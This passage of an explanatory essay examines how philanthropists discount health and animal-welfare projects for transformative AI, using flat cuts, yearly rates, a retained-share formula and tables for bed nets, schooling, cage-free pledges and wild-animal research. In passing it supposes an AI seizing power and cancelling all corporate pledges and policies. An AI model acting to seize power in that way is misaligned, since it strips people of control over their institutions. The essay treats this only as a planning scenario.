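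Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has responded to AI differently, by looking for new projects, which doesn't require a single discount for its old ones. Deena Mousa, who works on its global health programme, writes that philanthropy in this field has historically assumed "relative continuity with the past". She invites proposals for research, policy and practical projects that would improve health and incomes in a world that AI has changed.

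### A pledge that lasts 37 years, or nine

Animal charities have a similar problem with company pledges, which can take years to help any hens and are valuable only while companies keep them. One estimate for Anima International's Polish branch includes a curve showing the chance that a commitment is still relevant in each later year. Its median is 37 years. When Anima International asked for advice about transformative AI, West and Lizka drew a second curve that allows for deeper changes to the world, with a median of nine years.

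They called the second curve oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it. But they felt fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind, even one as crude as 10% a year.

When the median falls from 37 years to nine, the share of its value that a pledge loses depends on how long it would otherwise have helped hens. Suppose for simplicity that the chance of a pledge becoming irrelevant is the same every year, at 1.9% on the first curve and 7.4% on the second. A pledge that would otherwise help hens forever then loses about three-quarters of its value. One that would have helped them for thirty years loses about half, because the expected number of useful years falls from 23 to 11. One that would have helped them for five years loses only about 15%.

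### Why today's methods might stop working

A cage-free campaign depends on customers who can go elsewhere, managers who care what the public thinks, and a company that still buys eggs. West and Lizka doubt that such methods would still work in an economy transformed by AI. If human labour had no economic value, the people advocates now pressure might have no influence over farms. An AI that seized power could make every corporate pledge and government policy irrelevant at once. Less violent changes in government or ownership could have much the same effect. West and Lizka therefore advise counting effects after the transformation at about zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last.

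Advocates sometimes reply that the future might contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth a lot. West and Lizka reject this because they think that, without a specific reason to expect otherwise, a present campaign is about as likely to harm those animals as to help them. For example, the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth says that no being should have its genetic structure modified in a way that threatens its healthy functioning. West thinks making this rule permanent would be bad, even though it sounds good for animals, because it might stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain. Similarly, an AI with the goal of improving life for farmed animals might keep farms open to improve them.

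They make exceptions for money and skills that advocates can redirect, which might still be useful, and for parts of American law, which they think are unusually likely to survive. So a law protecting hens should be discounted differently from a restaurant's promise to protect the same hens.

### Effects that grow, and effects that cancel

Some effects of present work might grow after the transition. One reader of the notes suggested that future values will roughly reflect the wealth and power of people alive today. If so, a campaign that wins over a thousand influential people could matter long after the companies it targeted have disappeared. The reader thought this would probably, but not certainly, be good for animals. In the discussion of its new fund, Rethink Priorities said that animal charities might also achieve more in future if AI made it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms.

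Other effects might cancel out. If a campaign is as likely to do a given amount of harm in a transformed world as the same amount of good, its expected effect there is zero. But this justifies counting the effect as zero only in futures too strange to predict. Suppose there is a 40% chance that in 2045 people still buy eggs from companies that fear bad publicity. The pledge would have its ordinary benefit in those futures, and its unknown effects in the others would cancel out, so its expected benefit in 2045 would be 40% of what it would be if AI never came.

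Letting possible harms and benefits cancel out also makes sense only for someone who cares about the average outcome. A reader of the fund's announcement argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use to grow feed, which might harm soil ants and termites more than the campaigns help hens. Nobody knows whether the effect on these insects is good or bad. Someone who puts extra weight on avoiding harm might prefer to do nothing, even if the expected harm and benefit to insects were equal. Rethink Priorities replied that its model leaves out such indirect effects because the organization doesn't know their size or direction.

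One critic objected to the ten-year limit in West and Lizka's advice. He expected the full automation of remote work in about twenty years and saw no reason to ignore what happened after that. He also calculated how a strict limit would change the estimated value of a donation to the Shrimp Welfare Project, assuming its stunners would start work about a year and a half after the donation and then help shrimp for ten years. Counting only the first ten years after the donation leaves 84% of the estimated value, and counting only the first five leaves 34%. Research on the welfare of other invertebrates would lose more of its value, because it takes longer to help any animals.

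### The Cross-Cause Fund's flat 40%

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The fund cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except work on AI by 40%. This discount accounted for both the chance that humanity goes extinct and the chance that it survives but the work does less good.

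A member of the team set the 40% discount without using a model. He asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, what discount seemed right, then chose a figure based on their answers and his own judgement. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with a formal survey.

Another reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare work if AI was about to transform the world. The team member replied that raising the discount to 90% would not change the animal share much. AI work would get little more, and catastrophic risks as a whole would probably get less, because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

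This is surprising, since a project keeps only a sixth as much value after a 90% cut as after a 40% cut. It happens because of how the fund divides the money. Its model scores each charitable fund under 14 worldviews, which differ on how much animals matter, how much the far future counts and how to treat risk. It then combines the results, giving more weight to the worldviews that Rethink Priorities finds more plausible.

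Suppose an animal fund scores 100 under one worldview before any discount. A 40% discount lowers its score to 60, and a 90% discount lowers it to 10. The choice of discount changes which fund ranks higher only if an AI fund scores between 10 and 60 under the same worldview. If the AI fund scores below 10, the animal fund ranks higher with either discount, and if it scores above 60, the AI fund does.

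Few worldviews may fall in that range, because they differ so much in how they value AI work. Five of the 14, with 30% of the total weight, ignore all effects more than a hundred years away, which removes most of the estimated benefit of preventing extinction. Others mark down projects with a small chance of a huge success. Worldviews that count the far future in full may favour AI work whatever the discount.

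Two other features of the model keep the shares steady. A flat cut lowers the estimates for animal welfare and global health by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to move money between them. Each fund does less good per dollar as it receives more money, so even under a worldview that already favours AI work, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere.

Animal charities can lose much of their expected value and still keep a stable share of the money. With a 90% discount, the fund expects a dollar of animal welfare work to do a tenth as much good as it would without AI. It still spends roughly as much on that work, because the work remains the preferred choice under the worldviews that favor it.

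The team member accepted that different causes might need different discounts. A stock of face masks and other protective equipment, for example, could help against an engineered virus whether people or AI had designed it. The fund has since changed its model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a separate AI multiplier for each recipient fund, which can be greater than 1 if AI makes the work more effective, and deals with extinction separately. The discount on effects can also vary by worldview and across six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years away.

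The fund has now given away more than $700,000. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, says that this first round discounted work outside AI under worldviews that include a meaningful chance of an AI catastrophe soon. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* instead describes the effect of AI on each fund as an estimate that is the same under every worldview. Donors can enter their own figures in an online version of the model, but Rethink Priorities has not yet published its detailed analysis of which assumptions matter most.

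### One project under both discounts

A yearly discount rate and a flat cut can give a project the same total value but assign different values to the benefit in nearly every year. The table compares the fund's original 40% cut with Delaney's 3.8% yearly chance that AI arrives and ends the benefit, for a project that brings the same benefit each year for thirty years. It leaves out all other reasons for discounting.

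| Part of the benefit | Share left at 3.8% a year | Share left by a flat 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 93% | 60% |
| Year 10 | 68% | 60% |
| Year 20 | 46% | 60% |
| Year 30 | 31% | 60% |
| All thirty years | 58% | 60% |
| The same project, starting twenty years later | 27% | 60% |

The flat 40% cut is too large for work that produces its benefits quickly. A bed net protects people for about three years, so it would lose 40% of that protection to AI only if the transition came almost immediately. The cut is too small for slow work if AI is likely to come first and end the benefit. It also wouldn't help a foundation choose between shrimp stunners and a farming law due to take effect in twenty years, because it reduces the estimated benefits of both by the same 40%.

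The yearly rate distinguishes between these projects, but it has faults too. It gives AI the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. Delaney acknowledged that more of the probability belongs in later years, so his rate discounts the first few years too heavily. The discounting also continues indefinitely. A steady 3.8% from 2026 leaves only about a 6% chance that AI hasn't arrived by 2100, while the median expert in the LEAP survey gave a 20% chance that, by then, most panellists would not agree that AGI existed.

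Treating AI's arrival as a total loss causes a larger error. If half of a benefit would survive the transition, at least half of its expected value remains however far off the benefit is, but a discount rate of 3.8% leaves only 2% after a century. Halving the rate to 1.9% still leaves only about 15% after a century, and it makes the discount too small in the years when AI is most likely to arrive.

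## The three versions in one calculation

A yearly discount and a flat cut each combine extinction, cured diseases and fast growth in a single number, so a donor can't tell which of them matters most. A donor can instead list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, and estimate how much of a project's benefit would last in each. The same method can test a popular argument that joins the extinction and benevolent versions.

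### Disaster or utopia

*EA and AI safety schism*, a forum post by someone in their twenties who does operations work in AI safety, sums up this argument by saying that transformative AI "either kills us all or solves all problems". The writer expects one or the other within a couple of decades, with only a small chance of neither. A school that a charity opens this year will have no pupils if everyone dies, and if AI solves everything, its pupils would have had an excellent education without the charity's help.

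The argument is appealing partly because nobody has to know which outcome is coming. If extinction and a benevolent outcome are equally likely, either version alone would remove half of the school's later benefit, and the two together would remove all of it.

But this works only if disaster and utopia together cover nearly all the probability. Suppose they have a combined chance of 80%, and a project's later benefit lasts in full in every other future. That benefit then keeps 20% of its expected value. Bringing this below 10% requires a combined chance of more than 90%, or more than 80% if the other futures would preserve only half of the benefit.

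The remainder includes several quite different futures. Transformative AI might not arrive while the project is still doing good. If the benefit is due this century, the LEAP experts' median 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 is enough on its own to defeat the argument. An aligned AI might also obey human laws that block the best solutions, so people would still have to campaign to change them. Or a dictator might use AI to stay in power permanently, with the population alive but still poor.

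One reader of the post described an even more pessimistic view, without accepting it. On this view, aligning AGI is practically impossible, so things turn out well only if people don't build it. Someone with this view might put extinction at 70% and a future without AGI at 30%. A farming law due to take effect in 2045 would keep 30% of its value, because it would pay off only in the futures without AGI. This person is already trying to make those futures more likely, and the law's remaining value gives them a reason to improve those futures too.

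The argument also assumes that utopia would make all earlier work pointless, which is plausible for the school but not for saving a child's life. Even if extinction and utopia were the only possible outcomes and equally likely, saving the child would keep half of its later value.

### Does everything pass through AI?

Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities describe a more general argument, which they reject. It doesn't require the outcomes to be so extreme:

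1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and work in other areas has no significant effect on the future independently of AI.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI safety, alignment and similar problems.
4. So the only effective thing to do is to work directly on AI.

The first step is most plausible if the transition is a single event, such as the creation of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Clatterbuck's team think the transition may be many events, spread over years and affecting countries and industries in different ways. If AI changes a country's hospitals twenty years from now, research today on how to run them could do a great deal of good before then.

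They compare the first step to a forecast about nuclear weapons that opens the philosopher Bertrand Russell's essay *The Future of Mankind*, which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and Clatterbuck's team to 1951. Russell predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons. None did. Ordinary weapons, diplomacy and treaties still mattered even in warfare and international relations, where the bomb had changed most. A donor who treated Russell's list as complete would have seen little point in a long campaign against smallpox, which health workers wiped out in the 1970s.

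One failed forecast isn't much evidence about AI. Some of the reasons UnHerd suggests for the failure, such as the fear of retaliation and the cost of building an arsenal, may not apply to AI. Another reason is luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realised it was a false alarm. We can also only look back on predictions of extinction that failed, because nobody would be here to discuss Russell's first possibility if it had come true. And AI could do most of the world's work, while a bomb can only destroy things or threaten to. Russell's forecast does show that a very clever person can list three dramatic outcomes and leave out the one that happens.

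The first step is also ambiguous. An animal campaign might change what people want AI to do, and therefore how AI treats animals. All its later effects would then pass through AI, but they would still be effects of the campaign. To show that the campaign is useless, a defender of the argument has to make the much stronger claim that AI would block those effects.

The second step leaves out whatever a project achieves before the transition. A defender could reply that this is tiny compared with the future, but then the project still has value, even if AI work has more. The step also assumes that people know how to make the transition go better, which Clatterbuck's team doubt for the same reasons that others doubt present work on poverty or animals. If the transition is too unpredictable for a hospital researcher to plan for, the same may be true for someone writing AI policy.

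Suppose an AI project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing how the transition goes. If that change has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, the project is worth as much as a 1-in-5,000 chance of a change that is sure to be good. If the odds are 50–50, the project is worth nothing. Some projects may already have done harm. Clatterbuck's team think it plausible that people worried about AI helped to speed it up by founding and funding AI companies.

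This weakens the case for AI work, but less than it weakens the case for a farming law, because a safety measure only has to stay useful until the transition, while the law has to survive it. And if the future is valuable enough, even a 1-in-5,000 chance of improving it could be worth more than a certain benefit today.

On the third step, MacAskill wants people to take on neglected questions, including AI's power to persuade, which lies outside traditional AI safety work. Clatterbuck's team go further, suggesting that systems for detecting new diseases, and the international agreements behind them, might help governments cooperate in an AI emergency. They add that research on what animals feel could end up in the text that developers use to train AI. They don't claim that these are the best ways to improve the transition, and it would be a lucky coincidence if they were. Someone could defend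 the third step by counting all such work as AI work, but the conclusion would then give no one a reason to leave animal welfare or public health.

### The formula

Let b be the share of a project's benefit that would come before the transition. For each possible outcome, let p be its probability and k the fraction of the later benefit that would last. Then

retained share = b + (1 − b) × (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + p₃k₃ + …)

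The probabilities add up to 1. One outcome is that no transition comes while the project is still doing good, and its k is 1. In the other outcomes, k is 0 if the beneficiaries are dead or if AI would have given them the same thing anyway. It is between 0 and 1 if only some of the benefit lasts or, as in the growth version, if the beneficiaries have become so rich that the benefit matters less to them.

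The following odds are only an illustration:

- a 20% chance of no transition, in which all of the later benefit lasts
- a 10% chance of extinction, in which none of it does
- a 30% chance of full repair, meaning that AI solves the problem completely and the project's later benefit would have come anyway
- a 40% chance of partial change, in which AI remakes much of the economy but half of the later benefit lasts

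The sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.4. A project whose benefit comes entirely after the transition keeps 40% of its value. If half of the benefit comes before the transition, the project keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. At these odds, the Cross-Cause Fund's original 40% cut, which left 60%, would be right for a project that delivers a third of its benefit before the transition.

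The formula uses the same date for every kind of transition. Someone who expects extinction to come early and full repair to come late can calculate the retained share separately for each outcome and average the results, weighted by probability.

### Four projects

The table applies these odds to four projects. Any transition comes at the end of year ten, and each project's benefit is the same in every year it lasts. The columns for the four outcomes give k, the fraction of the later benefit that lasts.

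| Project, and its benefit without a transition | Share before the transition | No transition (20%) | Extinction (10%) | Full repair (30%) | Partial change (40%) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed net: sixty more years of life for a child | 17% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| Schooling: higher pay from year 6 to year 45 | 12.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Cage-free pledge: better lives for hens from year 1 to year 30 | 33% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 53% |
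| Wild-animal research: help for animals from year 21 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |

The bed net does best, even though only a sixth of its benefit comes in the first ten years, because full repair does not reduce the value of having saved the child. In the table, every later year of the child's life counts as an ordinary year, no richer or poorer than it would have been.

The table counts only higher pay as a benefit of the schooling programme. Full repair would give everyone a good income, whether or not they had the extra years at school. With partial change, some jobs might still pay more for education while others disappear, and 0.5 is a guess at the average. A parent who values education for its own sake would choose a higher figure.

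The 0.25 for the pledge is lower because the company, its promise and the demand for eggs would all have to survive.

The figures for research rely on an early analysis by the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports the scientific study of wild animals' welfare. In it, she tries to work out what AI means for the field. She expects the field to take about twenty years to start regularly producing findings that decision-makers take seriously. AI might then do in a handful of years what would otherwise take scientists 50 to 100, which would make much of today's research unnecessary.

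Some of it would probably keep its value, however. AI is likely to speed up theory and computer models before it speeds up experiments on animals, because someone still has to go into the field and take blood samples. Few officials have even heard of wild animal welfare, so work to make it a respectable subject could also matter after the transition. Wild Animal Initiative gives no estimate of how much of the value would last, and the 0.5 is again a guess.

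Slow research can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose it depends on five independent conditions, such as steady funding and political stability, and each has a 99% chance of lasting through any given year. The chance that all five last fifteen years is 47%. A donor should include this risk in the project's value before considering AI, and leave it out of the retained share to avoid counting it twice.

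A project can retain a smaller share of its value and still be the better choice. If the pledge would have done twice as much good per dollar as the bed net in a world without AI, it still does slightly more good after both discounts. The research would have to start at about 2.3 times the net's good per dollar to match it after the discounts.

### What would leave less than a tenth

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which replaces all the odds with those of the disaster-or-utopia argument. When one probability changes, the others keep their proportions to each other.

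| Assumption | Bed net | Schooling | Pledge | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 92% | 48% | 53% | 40% |
| Transition at the end of year 3 | 91% | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| A transition is certain | 90% | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Nothing lasts through partial change | 58% | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| Extinction has a 90% chance | 25% | 16% | 36% | 4% |
| Full repair has a 90% chance | 99% | 18% | 36% | 6% |
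| Extinction 50%, full repair 50% | 58% | 13% | 33% | 0% |

Only the research ever falls below 10% of its value, which happens once the chance of extinction passes about 78% or the chance of full repair passes about 83%. Changing the date of the transition makes no difference to the research, because all of its benefit comes late. The research keeps at least a fifth of its value even if a transition is certain, or if partial change would destroy all of its benefit.

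The other three projects bring more than a tenth of their benefit in the first ten years, so nothing that happens after year ten can take them below 10%. An earlier transition isn't enough by itself either, because too much of the benefit would survive it. For each of them, two assumptions have to change at once:

- The schooling programme falls below 10% if the transition comes by the end of year five, before the higher pay starts, and the chance of extinction or of full repair is as high as it has to be for the research.
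- The pledge does if the transition comes by the end of year two and extinction has a 90% chance.
- The bed net does if the transition comes by the end of year three and extinction has a 95% chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that last figure, but the survey medians are far lower.

The last row shows how much the effect of the disaster-or-utopia argument depends on the project. Someone who fully accepts the argument should expect nothing from research that would first help animals in twenty years, but should still expect a bed net to keep more than half its value. That share is higher the more hopeful they are about utopia.

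### When the transition adds value

In the first table, k is never more than 1. But a transition can also make a project's later benefit larger, and then the retained share can be more than 100%. For example, if full repair makes the rest of the child's life twice as valuable, through better health or a longer life, the bed net's retained share is 117%.

The research could become more valuable because AI needs good data. If scientists have measured stress hormones in thousands of wild birds before the transition, AI models could use the results to predict which changes to a forest would help the birds. If partial change doubled the value of such research, its retained share would be 100%, and if it tripled the value, 140%. Wild Animal Initiative also points out that 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each might achieve much more than 50 scientists with ten each, so training more people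 now could still be worthwhile.

AI might also make an existing disagreement more urgent. Conservationists and animal rights advocates mostly want people to leave nature alone, while those who study wild animal welfare hope to eventually relieve suffering whatever its cause. This disagreement matters little while hardly anyone knows how to help wild animals. If AI suddenly made hundreds of interventions possible, earlier work to resolve the disagreement could determine whether people used any of them.

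Some projects become more valuable because AI makes the problem they address worse, as it might with biological weapons. If AI made a crueller way of farming animals profitable, a law against it would do more good than in a world without AI. Work to prevent nuclear war could become more valuable for the same reason.

The largest gains would come from projects that influence what AI does. Suppose that, under partial change, the pledge campaign has a 5% chance of leading governments to protect hens permanently, and that this would be worth forty times the pledge's ordinary later benefit. If nothing else from the pledge survives, its k under partial change is 0.05 × 40, or 2, and its retained share is 100%. But the campaign might backfire, perhaps by leading to permanent rules that keep egg farms open with slightly better barns. If there is a 2.5% chance of a harm as large as that gain, k falls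 to 1 and the retained share to 73%. If the harm is as likely as the gain, k is 0 and the share is 47%, which is less than the table's 53%. An advocate who claims that AI will multiply the value of a campaign therefore has to explain why a large benefit is more likely than a large harm.
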